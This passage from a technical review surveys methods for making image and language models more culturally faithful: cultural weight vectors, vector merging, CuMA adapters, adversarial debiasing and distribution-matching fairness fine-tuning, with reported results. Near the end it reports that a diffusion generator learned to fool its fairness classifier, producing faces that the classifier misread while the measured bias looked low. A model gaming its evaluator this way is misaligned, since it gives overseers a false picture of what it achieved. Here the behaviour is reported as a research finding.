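LoRA does not prevent such side effects, because the weights it adds act on every input, including prompts about other cultures. Developers could load the Iranian weights only when a prompt mentions Iran, but that doesn't help with the prompt "a wedding", which names no country, or with a prompt for a wedding between families from two countries. For those prompts, a single model has to combine what it learned about several cultures.

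Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can also lower a model's accuracy on the subject those examples cover. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B only on questions about applying cultural taboos in realistic situations lowered its accuracy from 0.756 to 0.690, because the model overreacted to sensitive words and ignored the cultural context.

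### Cultural vectors and new activities

For images, Malakouti and colleagues measured these losses with Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each of the 16 countries in CULTIVate, they fine-tuned the denoising network on 100 synthetic pictures from three commercial image generators. Training ran for 1,500 steps with four pictures per step, so each picture was used 60 times.

They call the resulting change in the weights a cultural vector, τ. If θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and θ_ft for the fine-tuned ones, then

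τ = θ_ft − θ₀, and the adjusted model is θ₀ + ατ.

Here α is a number the user chooses after training, unrelated to LoRA's scaling factor. Setting α = 0 gives the pretrained model, and α = 1 gives the fully fine-tuned one. Any value in between applies part of the change and needs no further training.

To test new activities, the researchers set aside ten activities per country, 160 in all, and trained on the others. The FAITH scores, on the scale from 1 to 5, were:

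| Version | Main test | Held-out activities |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 3.75 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned on synthetic pictures | 4.28 | 3.65 |
| 0.7 of that change | 4.46 | 3.82 |
| 0.7 of the change from real photographs | 4.13 | 3.68 |

Full fine-tuning gained 0.53 points on the main test. On new activities, the score fell from 3.69 to 3.65, a drop too small to prove harm with only one picture per prompt. Alignment improved there from 3.42 to 3.62 and hallucination from 1.99 to 1.88, but exaggeration worsened from 2.35 to 2.78, which cancelled out those gains. The model had learned something about each country that carried over to new activities, but it also overstated the stereotypes. The scaled version kept a gain of 0.13 on new activities, less than a fifth of its gain on the main test.

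The effect of α on the main test is not a steady rise:

| α | Alignment | Exaggeration | Hallucination | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 3.44 | 2.28 | 1.92 | 3.75 |
| 0.3 | 4.05 | 1.88 | 1.56 | 4.20 |
| 0.5 | 4.32 | 1.84 | 1.31 | 4.39 |
| 0.7 | 4.56 | 2.00 | 1.18 | 4.46 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 4.49 | 2.39 | 1.26 | 4.28 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 4.61 | 4.00 | 1.59 |

A small step reduces exaggeration, perhaps because the model replaces a generic stereotype with more specific details. Beyond about α = 0.5, exaggeration rises again, and at α = 2 the images lose coherence. A random change with the same mean and variance as the cultural vector left FAITH almost unchanged on this test (3.77), so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. On CulturalFrames, a second benchmark, the peak is much flatter, with 4.39 at α = 0.7 and 4.35 at α = 1. The researchers compared values of α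 on the same prompts they used for the main results, which tends to overstate how well the best value performs.

Full fine-tuning also lowered scores for some subjects that the pretrained model already drew well. FAITH fell from 4.39 to 4.27 for concerts and from 4.24 to 4.07 for funerals, while games, the weakest category, rose from 2.89 to 4.22. With α = 0.7, the scores for concerts and funerals stayed near their original levels.

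The automatic scores could favour synthetic data because they came from GPT-4o, whose developer also made some of the generators behind the training pictures. People from ten of the countries also compared the two versions, and they preferred the one trained on synthetic pictures to the one trained on photographs in 62.1% of their judgments, which partly addresses this concern.

Changing fewer weights is another way to limit side effects. When Malakouti and colleagues trained only the second stage of the network's decoder, the component scores gave a FAITH of 4.41, close to the 4.46 from training the whole network. *Where Culture Fades* similarly fine-tunes only a layer that responds strongly to cultural wording, and reports consistent gains on CultureVQA, a benchmark unrelated to the prompts used to develop the method.

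### Interference between countries

In a smaller test with four countries, Malakouti and colleagues applied one country's vector to prompts about the others, then averaged in more vectors. The FAITH scores were:

| Vectors applied | Iran | Turkey | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31 | 2.64 | 3.79 | 3.92 |
| Iran | 3.89 | 3.12 | 2.80 | 2.48 |
| Iran and United States | 3.73 | 3.16 | 3.88 | 4.23 |
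| Iran, United States and China | 3.45 | 2.78 | 3.82 | 4.30 |

Iran's vector helped Turkey almost as much as it helped Iran, but it badly damaged the other two. Adding the American vector repaired the damage, but Iran's gain fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with a second vector and to 0.14 with a third. The researchers attribute this decline to interference between cultures. Dilution probably contributes as well, because averaging three vectors leaves only a third of each.

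A test with eight countries produced the same trade-off. As the researchers merged more vectors, average faithfulness across all eight countries generally rose, but faithfulness to the countries in the merge fell.

The 16 weight changes hardly overlap. In one important block, their effective rank, which measures how many independent directions a set of vectors uses, was 15.83 out of a possible 16. But the changes they cause in the network's activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer, had an effective rank of only 2.93. Different weight changes therefore have much the same effect inside the network. Some of that shared effect may not be cultural, because the training pictures for all 16 countries came from the same three generators, so every vector could also carry the generators' visual style.

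Merging is most useful for a country with no training pictures. To simulate this, the researchers left out each country in turn and merged the vectors of the other 15. Simple averaging scored 3.57, below the pretrained model's 3.75. TIES, an existing method designed to reduce conflicts between vectors, scored even lower, at 3.43. It keeps the largest half of the changes in each vector, finds the direction with the larger total for each weight, and averages the changes in that direction. For a prompt about New Year's in the United States, the model merged with TIES produced a picture of an unrelated wedding.

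### Two remedies for interference

Cultural Activation Preservation (CAP) addresses the problem during training. While the network learns about one country, it also processes captioned pictures from the others, and an extra loss penalises changes in its activations:

L_CAP = average of ‖h_θ − h_θ₀‖² / ‖h_θ₀‖²

The average runs over the pictures, noise levels and blocks of the network. For the same input, h_θ is a block's activation in the model under training and h_θ₀ is its activation in the pretrained model. If an activation changes by 20% of its length, the ratio is 0.04. The total loss is the usual noise-prediction loss plus λ times L_CAP, with λ = 0.1. The L_CAP term gives the procedure some information about cultures it would otherwise ignore, but it also preserves the pretrained model's errors about them until those cultures' own vectors correct the errors.

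In the four-country test, average alignment was 3.42 for the pretrained model. Adding Iran's vector alone lowered it to 2.87 without CAP and raised it to 3.73 with CAP. With all three vectors, it was 3.41 without CAP and 3.85 with CAP. The researchers also tried a simpler penalty on changes in the network's final noise estimate. At the strongest setting of this penalty, alignment with three vectors reached 3.80, so much of the benefit seems to come from including the other countries in training, and less from the choice of activations.

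For a country with no training pictures, the researchers developed Descriptor-Guided Merging (DGM), which gives more weight to similar countries. Language models write short descriptions of each country's clothing, objects, actions and scenes. A text encoder turns each description into numbers, and the average for a country c is z_c. For a target country t and a source country s, the method computes

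ã_s = max(0, sim(z_s, z_t) − μ), a_s = ã_s / Σã, and τ̂_t = Σ a_s τ_s,

where sim measures similarity and μ is the average similarity between the target and all the sources. Suppose four source countries have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Their average is 0.7, so the first two exceed it by 0.2 and 0.1 and receive weights of two-thirds and one-third. The other two receive nothing.

DGM raised simple averaging from 3.57 to 3.72 and TIES from 3.43 to 3.82. Only the second result beats the pretrained model, by 0.07, and it is far below the 4.46 from a country's own vector. People preferred TIES with DGM more clearly, giving it an average rank of 1.72 on 301 prompts from 11 countries, compared with 2.08 for the pretrained model and 2.20 for plain TIES. The similarity between countries' vectors correlates with the similarity between their descriptions (r = 0.75), which supports using text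 as a guide. However, if the language models describe a country badly, DGM will choose the wrong neighbours.

Some transfer between countries is useful. The researchers computed the average difference between vectors from photographs and vectors from synthetic pictures for the five countries of the Global North. Adding this difference to the synthetic vectors of the Global South lowered their exaggeration from 2.07 to 1.85. It also lowered alignment from 4.56 to 4.42 and left FAITH almost unchanged.

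### Better answers for five groups, worse for others

Language models can show similar side effects. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* uses 63 personas, each combining a country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age group and education level. The researchers asked each model 100 times per persona how important God is in that person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10, and compared the answers with those in the World Values Survey. They measured misalignment as the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets of answers, divided by 9, the largest possible distance on this scale.

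They then fine-tuned Bielik-11B, a Polish model, with LoRA for the five personas on which it performed worst, all of them Americans under 65. For men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 90% of the model's answers were 5, while 37% of the real respondents had chosen 10. The researchers trained the model on 1,180 survey answers and left out every question about religion, so the test covered a topic outside the training examples.

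They did the same for Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, whose five worst-served personas were all Chinese. The changes in misalignment were:

| Model and personas | Number | Average change | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik: five American targets | 5 | −16.8% | 5 | 0 |
| Bielik: other Americans | 12 | +6.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Bielik: Slovaks | 23 | −10.4% | 20 | 3 |
| Bielik: Chinese | 23 | +50.2% | 3 | 20 |
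| Qwen: five Chinese targets | 5 | +13.9% | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen: other Chinese | 18 | +27.6% | 2 | 16 |
| Qwen: Slovaks | 23 | +1.6% | 9 | 10 |
| Qwen: Americans | 17 | −13.5% | 15 | 1 |

After training, Bielik's five worst-served personas were all Chinese, four of them aged 65 or over and the fifth aged 50 to 64. The worst-served group was now Chinese men aged 65 or over with little education, whose distance had risen by 251% to 0.439, higher than the 0.365 of the worst-served American group before training. The average increase across the 58 personas that the researchers had not targeted was only 0.019 and not statistically significant, because gains for Slovaks offset much of the increase for other groups. Across all 63 personas, average misalignment rose slightly, from about 0.23 to 0.25.

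The researchers report that Bielik's side effects grew with cultural distance, with a correlation of 0.57. They define this distance as the gap between a country's average answer about God and the average answer in the country whose personas they trained on. With three countries, the distance takes only three values: 0 for the United States, 0.3 for Slovakia and 3.9 for China. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between China and the other two, and the untargeted Americans, at a distance of 0, did worse than the Slovaks. For Qwen, the correlation was −0.71, meaning that the more distant groups improved.

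A simpler possible explanation is that both models mainly learned to give higher numbers, whatever the question or the person. Bielik's answers moved up the scale, which makes them more accurate for Americans and Slovaks, whose average answers are 6.7 and 6.4, and less accurate for the Chinese, who average 2.8. Qwen's answers for the worst-served Chinese persona also moved up, although the training was meant to bring the model closer to Chinese respondents. The researchers believe instead that Bielik learned how Americans tend to answer and that Qwen was hard to correct because of its size and earlier training. A single survey question is not enough to show which explanation is right. For future work, the researchers suggest penalizing training that makes the model less accurate for untargeted groups, which would do for survey answers roughly what CAP does for images.

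### CuMA and the claim of gradient interference

Training on all groups instead of a few would at least make the loss reflect harm to each of them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CUMA* that this is not enough, because training on groups with opposing values pulls the same weights in different directions. The model then settles on a bland average, which they call mean collapse. Their method, CuMA (Cultural Mixture of Adapters), gives the model eight sets of LoRA weights, or adapters, and a router that chooses between them for each token.

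An embedding model first turns a description such as "a 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand" into a list of numbers, e. The router combines e with h, the network's current representation of the text, and gives each adapter a score. The two adapters with the highest scores then contribute to the output:

h′ = W₀h + g₁B₁A₁h + g₂B₂A₂h

W₀ is the frozen weight matrix, and the weights g₁ and g₂ add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. An extra loss encourages the router to use all eight adapters. Answers from people with different profiles can therefore train different adapter weights, even when the question is the same.

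Sun and colleagues tested CuMA on questions from the World Values Survey, with the person's profile in the prompt. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Method | Weights trained | Accuracy | Wasserstein-1 | Accuracy on held-out profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 31.7% | 0.385 | – |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.37% | 40.1% | 0.270 | 32.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 45.5% | 0.223 | – |
| HydraLoRA | 2.31% | 45.4% | 0.279 | 36.2% |
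| CuMA, rank 8 | 1.53% | 49.0% | 0.198 | – |
| CuMA, rank 64 | 4.15% | 50.6% | 0.188 | 48.1% |

HydraLoRA also has several adapters, but its router receives only h. Held-out profiles combine attributes, such as age, gender and education within a country, in ways that were absent from the training data. LoRA lost nearly all its gain on these profiles, which is surprising because its training data included other people from the same region. CuMA lost only 2.5 points.

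Extra capacity alone doesn't explain these large improvements. Full fine-tuning changes every weight and still does worse. Eight rank-8 adapters also have the same total size as one rank-64 adapter, so the rank-8 version's additional weights are mostly in the router.

The evidence that gradient interference caused the problem is much weaker. Sun and colleagues never measure the gradients. In their proof of mean collapse, they assume that the model's answers follow a single bell curve. If half the population answers 1 and half answers 10, the best-fitting bell curve is centred on 5.5, which nobody chose. But a language model can give 1 and 10 a probability of 50% each. The prompt also includes the person's profile, so the model can answer differently for different people.

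They also point out that the ordinary fine-tuned models divide probability more evenly among the options, with an average entropy of about 1.38 compared with 1.17 for CuMA. But people with the same profile often disagree, and a well-calibrated model should reflect that, so higher entropy is not necessarily worse. The shorter Wasserstein distance is better evidence because it compares the predictions with human answers.

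Removing parts of CuMA gives a more direct test. Without the demographic input to the router, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 47.1%, while the distance rose only from 0.188 to 0.197. That input therefore accounts for about a third of CuMA's lead over LoRA in accuracy, but little of its lead in distance. Letting all eight adapters contribute to every answer lowered accuracy to 48.1%. Both results suggest that separation helps somewhat. Removing both the demographic input and the loss that balances the adapters raised the distance more, to 0.266.

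The router learned to separate demographic groups more on survey questions, where different groups shared 18.2% of their adapters, than on mathematics problems, where they shared 76.4%. This separation does not prove that the groups' gradients would have conflicted in a shared model.

A direct test would compare the gradients for different cultures, as *MAPES* (2026) does for four general training goals, including helpfulness and instruction-following. The cosine similarity between those gradients, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, averaged 0.51 with a minimum of 0.39, so a small step could improve all four goals at once. This was true even though at least one of the four gradients had a different sign from the others at about 71% of the weights examined. Cultural values may conflict more than these goals do, but the CuMA experiments do not establish this.

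CuMA also needs information about the user, which may be missing, wrong or private. Its rank-8 version took 125 milliseconds to produce the first token, compared with 46 for LoRA.

### General knowledge and the ability to follow instructions

Cultural training can also lower a model's scores on subjects that have little to do with culture. *From Surveys to Narratives* trained separate LoRA weights for ten cultures on World Values Survey answers, then tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics and biology. The average score fell from 35.05 to 33.57 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.38 to 42.78 for the version trained to follow instructions.

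The averages hide much larger differences. For the basic model, the Turkish weights lowered the score to 19.74, while the Bengali weights raised it to 48.67. Training probably changed how reliably the model answered in the required form, since survey answers are unlikely to have erased or taught so much biology. Results for Gemma-2-9B support this explanation. After training only on Wikipedia articles about the cultures, it scored 8.23, well below the roughly 25 expected from guessing among four options.

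*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier studies that reached similar conclusions. One found that performance declined after fine-tuning mainly because models lost the ability to follow instructions. Another found that fine-tuning distorts how a model infers which task it has been given, without erasing its abilities. The model fails users either way, but a lost answer format is much easier to restore than lost knowledge.

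The ability to follow instructions can also account for apparent cultural gains. On a test of recognising offensive language in the ten cultures, survey training cut the instruction-following Llama model's share of unusable answers from 21.2% to 10.8%, but its score fell slightly, from 30.0 to 28.0.

Training on a more varied mix of survey answers, Wikipedia articles and short stories about social norms raised the MMLU score to 52.61 for the instruction-following Llama model and 64.94 for Gemma. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) describes a model for images and text whose cultural training included ordinary multilingual examples throughout. Its general performance dropped when the cultural data first appeared but ended above its starting level. When the original training data are unavailable, *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning* proposes having the model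 generate substitute examples before training begins.

The mix that protects general knowledge best may not keep cultures most distinct. *From Surveys to Narratives* measures distinctness by testing every set of cultural weights on every culture:

C-DIST = average over cultures of (score of the culture's own weights / best score of any weights)

If the Korean weights score 30 on Korean texts and another culture's weights score 40, Korea contributes 0.75 to C-DIST. For the instruction-following Llama model, C-DIST was 0.76 with survey answers alone, 0.89 with the stories added, and 0.76 again with Wikipedia also added. Low values are easier to interpret than high ones, because ten identical sets of weights would get a perfect score of 1.

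## Adversarial debiasing and the cultural detail it misses

Adversarial debiasing needs only a group label for each training example, such as a country or an ethnicity, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs good examples of every culture that developers want the model to represent better. During training, the model learns to hide the group label from the adversary. Researchers developed the method for decisions such as hiring, where a person's group should not affect the result. Culture is a harder case, because a picture of a Korean wedding should look different from an Indian one.

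### Two networks with opposing goals

The first part of the model, the encoder, turns an input into a list of numbers, z. The rest of the model uses z for its ordinary task, such as predicting a missing word, while the adversary uses z to predict the group label. Their goals are:

- Adversary: make L_adv as small as possible.
- Model: make L_task − λL_adv as small as possible.

L_task is the loss on the ordinary task. L_adv is the adversary's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label. The weight λ sets how much performance on the ordinary task is traded for hiding the label.

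The model benefits when the adversary does badly, and the stable solution is for z to have the same distribution in both groups, so that the adversary can do no better than chance. With two equally common groups, the adversary then gives each a probability of 0.5, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. An adversary that is always wrong would not help the model for long. If it labelled every Korean example "India" and every Indian example "Korea", it could get everything right by swapping its answers.

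Engineers can train both networks in one pass by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary, as Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) do in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*. The layer passes z to the adversary unchanged. During backpropagation, it flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before the gradient reaches the encoder.

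To follow one update, suppose z is a single number, equal to 2 for a text about an Indian wedding. The adversary computes the probability of "India" as 1/(1 + e^(−vz)), where v is its only weight, currently 0.5.

1. The product vz is 1, so the adversary gives "India" a probability of 0.73. Its loss is 0.31.
2. The gradient of this loss for v is (0.73 − 1) × 2 = −0.54. With a step size of 0.1, v rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and the adversary becomes better at recognising Indian texts.
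3. The gradient for z is (0.73 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.13. Following it would raise z and make the label easier to read. The reversal layer turns it into +0.13, which pushes z down.
4. The ordinary task also has a gradient for z, say −0.05, which pushes z up. With λ = 1, the total is +0.08 and the encoder's weights change so that z falls. With λ = 0.2, the total is −0.02 and z rises.

In this example, the ordinary task outweighs the adversarial term whenever λ is below about 0.37, and the information about India stays in z. Over many updates, the adversary finds new clues and the encoder removes them, as far as λ allows. Developers then discard the adversary. Even if the adversary's accuracy ended at chance level, a larger or better-trained network might still recover the label.

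### From classifiers to generated text

Brian Zhang, Blake Lemoine and Margaret Mitchell described the best-known form of the method in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018). They trained an adversary to predict a protected attribute, such as sex, from a classifier's output. In one version they also gave the adversary the correct answer, so the classifier could still use any group difference that the correct answer explained.

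Hugo Berg and colleagues extended the idea to image-text models in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022). They trained a few extra tokens in front of each text query to make it harder for an adversary to infer a protected attribute from how closely the text matched the image. For dialogue, *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning* (2020) separated gender features the researchers considered unbiased from biased ones, and generated replies using only the unbiased features and the meaning of the conversation. That model had to be trained from scratch, which is expensive.

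In *Bias Mitigation for Large Language Models using Adversarial Learning*, Ernst, Marton and colleagues continued training BERT, an existing language model, instead of training a new model from scratch. BERT filled in missing words in the first sentences of online biographies, while an adversary predicted each person's gender from BERT's internal representation. They changed only the last layers, and training took about 18 hours. The resulting models then completed sentences about women and men, taken from BOLD, a benchmark for biased text.

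Automatic classifiers rated the completions for sentiment (the overall tone) and regard (the attitude towards the person). The last four columns of the table give z-scores for the difference between women and men. Values above 1.96 are statistically significant at the 5% level. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Version | Perplexity | Negative sentiment | Positive sentiment | Negative regard | Positive regard |
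|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 14.07 | 2.81 | 5.43 | 1.43 | 4.20 |
| Further training, no adversary | 9.72 | 3.30 | 2.61 | 0.80 | 4.34 |
| Adversary, λ = 1 | 9.78 | 0.95 | 3.02 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| Adversary, λ = 3 | 9.96 | 1.46 | 2.25 | 0.22 | 2.30 |
| Real endings from Wikipedia | – | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.31 | 3.04 |

The second row is the right comparison because further training alone changed several scores. The adversary with λ = 3 reduced all four differences relative to that row, although that version also had more training data. With λ = 1, two differences shrank and two grew. Perplexity rose only slightly in both cases. When the researchers used the models to classify people's professions, the adversary made the results fairer but less accurate. A simpler method that rebalances the training data gave the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

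With λ = 1, the difference in positive regard is far smaller than in the real sentences (0.56 against 3.04). That may be welcome for a difference in attitudes to women and men. But if the measure were of how cultures differ in what people eat or wear, a model that showed smaller differences than exist in real life would be less accurate.

An adversary can find clues that people overlook. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used a dataset of 24,000 synthetic CVs whose biographies also exist in a version without names, pronouns and titles. A classifier identified gender with 97 to 99.5% accuracy from the original biographies and 75 to 80% from the cleaned ones, depending on how they converted the text into numbers. Similarly, deleting "India" from a caption would leave other clues, such as the sari and the food. Adversarial training improved fairness mainly on the original biographies, so it did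 not replace the cleaning.

Both teams' experiments concern gender. Ernst and colleagues suggest studying ethnic groups in later research, but neither team tested whether training preserves details such as dishes, garments or customs, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about cultural faithfulness. The case against using the method for culture is based on what its objective rewards.

### Why two countries' weddings would come to look alike

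Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of weddings in India and Korea, and the only difference an adversary can see is the colour of the bride's dress. The dress is red in 80% of the Indian pictures and 10% of the Korean ones. The best strategy is to answer "India" for red and "Korea" for any other colour, which is correct in 80% of the Indian pictures and 90% of the Korean ones, or 85% overall. In general, with two equally common groups,

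best accuracy = ½ + ½D,

where D is the total variation distance between the groups: half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, added up over everything the adversary can see. Here D is 0.7.

The adversary is at chance only if D is zero, so red dresses must be equally common in both countries. The generator could use red in 45% of both sets, or dress every bride in the same neutral colour. Either change raises the adversary's lowest possible loss from 0.42 to 0.69. With λ = 1, making the dresses alike therefore lowers the model's total loss unless the change adds more than about 0.28 to the ordinary loss. If the adversary's input also includes the food, the venue and the guests, these must match too for it to stay at chance.

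This kind of invariance makes sense when the prompt names no country. Suppose pictures of "a doctor" show people from one ethnic group 90% of the time, and pictures of "a cleaner" show them 30% of the time. Someone who saw only the person's apparent ethnicity could guess the occupation with 80% accuracy. Training the model against an adversary that makes the same guess would push the two shares together, removing an association that neither prompt specified. Similarly, a language model shouldn't explain arithmetic less well to someone with a Nigerian name.

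Even then, invariance does not guarantee coverage. The adversary is at chance when the group has the same share in both occupations, whether that share is 60% or 100%. A generator that draws an American scene for every prompt that doesn't name a country could also leave this adversary at chance.

### Letting the adversary see the prompt

One possible remedy is to give the adversary the prompt along with the picture, much as Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell gave theirs the correct answer. For "a wedding in Korea", the adversary can predict the label from the prompt alone. Its loss is close to zero whatever the picture looks like, so it passes back almost no gradient that would train the generator to remove the Korean dress.

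However, giving the adversary the full prompt also makes it of little use. The picture depends only on the prompt and random noise, so it contains no further information about a label fixed in advance, such as the country where a training photograph was taken. If the label instead comes from a classifier applied to the finished picture, training against the adversary is harmful. For the prompt "a wedding", the model could raise the adversary's loss by generating ambiguous scenes that the classifier cannot reliably assign to any country.

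A compromise would be to tell the adversary only which country the prompt names, if any, and have it guess the rest of the prompt from the person's apparent ethnicity. This would still discourage the model from linking ethnicity to occupation for "a doctor" and "a cleaner", without penalizing Korean or Indian dress. But it also wouldn't penalize any stereotype attached to a named country. The mosque behind the Iranian handshake identifies Iran just as a correct greeting does, and a country label doesn't indicate which of the two is accurate.

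A version of this problem arose with the 2020 dialogue generator, which kept some gender features and removed others. For culture, someone would have to specify which differences are real, and fine-tuning requires much the same knowledge. Neither Ernst and colleagues nor Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested an adversary that is given the user's request, so the compromise remains a proposal.

### Matching a target distribution instead

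Many diffusion-model researchers now push the generator directly towards a target distribution. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) argues that earlier methods for these models weakened biased associations without giving users control over the result, and that equal shares are not always the fairest choice. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) compares 14 methods, 12 of which accept any target proportions.

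Shen and colleagues have the generator draw a batch of pictures for one prompt, and a fixed classifier estimates the probability of each label for each picture. The program then draws a random set of labels from the target distribution and assigns them to the pictures in the way that requires the least total change. It repeats this for many random sets, or calculates the average exactly, and gives each picture the label it received most often. The loss is

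L_align = (1/N) Σ (−ln p_i),

where N is the number of pictures and p_i is the classifier's probability for the label assigned to picture i. The sum leaves out pictures whose assigned label varied too much between the random sets.

Suppose the classifier gives four wedding pictures probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 for "Korea" rather than "India", and the target is half and half. The 0.9 picture is assigned to Korea unless all four random labels are "India", which gives a confidence of 15/16. The 0.4 picture is assigned to India with the same confidence. The other two assignments have a confidence of 11/16. With a threshold of 0.8, the loss keeps the first picture Korean, pushes the last one towards India, and excludes the other two.

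Extra losses keep the faces realistic and the new pictures similar to the original generator's. Shen and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on 1,000 occupations and testing on 50 others. They measured bias as the difference between two groups' shares, averaged over all pairs of groups. When they balanced gender and race together, gender bias fell from 0.67 to 0.16 and racial bias from 0.42 to 0.09. The score for how well pictures matched their prompts stayed at 0.39.

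Although this method also uses a second network, its goal is in one respect the opposite of adversarial debiasing. An adversary pushes the model to make the label unreadable. A fixed classifier pushes it to make the assigned label easy to read, so the Indian wedding should look clearly Indian to the classifier. The likely fault is therefore exaggeration or deception, where the adversary's is erasure. (The same kind of classifier score can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning.)

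Shen and colleagues found that the generator became better at fooling the classifier when they fine-tuned the denoising network instead of the text encoder. It made faces that the classifier assigned to one gender but that looked like the other to people, and it damaged the texture of the skin. The measured gender bias was nearly the same, 0.22 against 0.23, and the pictures were closer to the originals, perhaps because the faces had changed less than the classifier indicated. Shen and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the text encoder. A true adversary keeps learning during training, so it could adapt to some of these tricks.

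### Steering a batch without retraining

Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, leave the generator's weights unchanged and adjust its internal activations while it denoises a batch. A small predictor estimates the mix of groups from these activations, and each adjustment moves the estimate closer to the target:

h′ = h − γ∇L(p̂, p*),

where h holds the activations for the batch, p̂ is the estimated mix, p* is the target, L measures the distance between them and γ sets the size of the adjustment.

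Parihar and colleagues compared steering the whole batch with assigning a gender to each picture in advance. They sorted pictures of women by how confidently a classifier recognised them as female, then forced them to become male. Pictures near the classifier's boundary changed easily, while those far from it came out distorted. Steering the whole batch mostly changes the easy cases. With culture, the generator might therefore convert its most generic weddings, which are nearest to the boundary between countries, and add just enough local detail to cross it. The researchers worked mainly with faces, so they did not test this.

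*Debias Anything* also steers a batch of images during denoising, but it defines the groups in words instead of training a predictor on labelled examples. A pair of sentences such as "a person with eyeglasses" and "a person without eyeglasses" gives a direction in the space of an image-text encoder. At every step, the method assigns the images to the groups they most resemble, within fixed quotas, and pushes each image towards its group.

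The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts about occupations. Discrepancy is the distance between the achieved and target shares. FID compares generated pictures with a reference set. Lower values are better for both.

| Method | Discrepancy: gender | Discrepancy: age | Discrepancy: race | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120.1 |
| *Balancing Act* | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 | 126.9–151.7 |
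| Shen and colleagues | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 161.5 |
| *Debias Anything* | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 | 110.6–114.7 |

The figures for the two older methods come from another team's tests, and the newest method's results come from a single run. Text descriptions seem able to reduce an imbalance without labelled pictures, although a sizeable gap remains. D'Audiffret and colleagues also point out that steering can only produce what the generator can draw. Male nurses remained hard to obtain, and a Ghanaian wedding would presumably be even harder to obtain from a generator that has never learned what one looks like.

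The target must also suit the prompt. Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, note that Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of Nazi soldiers because the system enforced diversity regardless of what the user wanted. Equal shares may be reasonable for "a doctor", but they make a picture of a particular army inaccurate. Choosing the right target for each prompt takes historical and cultural knowledge that adversarial debiasing does not supply.

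### Differences inside a label

L_align depends on the pictures only through the classifier's probabilities, so two sets of pictures with the same probabilities have the same loss, whatever else they show. A generator could match the target exactly by drawing the same North Indian wedding every time it is supposed to draw an Indian one. Training against an adversary that predicts countries pushes pictures of different countries to look alike, but the adversary's loss doesn't encourage variety within a country or correct a custom assigned to the wrong region.

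The labels in these experiments are much broader than countries. Shen and colleagues started with eight racial categories but merged them into four because their classifiers could not reliably distinguish some of the original eight. White, Middle Eastern and Latino people became one class, and East and Southeast Asians another. If the four classes are meant to have equal shares, the first should make up 25% of the pictures, but the loss would be just as low if none of those pictures showed a Middle Eastern person.

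Balancing some labels can also change unlabelled characteristics. In the experiment with gender and race, the average share of older people fell from 20.2% to 14.7%. Shen and colleagues then added an age target of 25%, which brought the share to 24.8%. In one example from *Debias Anything*, steering a face generator towards equal numbers of women and men left every face looking straight ahead from the centre of the picture. Adding a term that rewards unusual pictures restored some of the variety.

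Adding labels helps only up to a point, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Shen and colleagues generated 160 pictures per prompt to measure eight combinations of gender and race, or 20 per group. Sixteen countries with five regions each would make 80 groups and require 1,600 pictures per prompt at the same rate. The classifier would also have to recognise each region reliably, which is doubtful because broad racial categories already caused difficulty.

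Describing groups in words removes the need for labelled pictures, but the result then depends on what the encoder associates with those words. *IndicFairFace* found that such encoders are biased towards a few Indian states. Steering pictures towards the word "Indian" could strengthen that bias, even if the overall share of Indians looks correct.

### What people notice in the details

Studies of existing generators show that output can have the correct country or category and still miss much of the cultural detail. None of these studies tests adversarial debiasing or distribution matching, so they show what such methods could miss but not whether the methods have caused damage.

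Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *CuRe*, collected 300 cultural artefacts from 64 countries, in 32 categories such as dumplings and hats. They recruited three people per country through an online platform and had them rate pictures of artefacts from their own country on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were:

| Generator | Likely to be found in your country | Shows the named artefact | Resembles real photographs |
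|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.99 | 2.53 | 2.40 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 2.81 | 2.25 | 2.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.72 | 2.18 | 2.09 |

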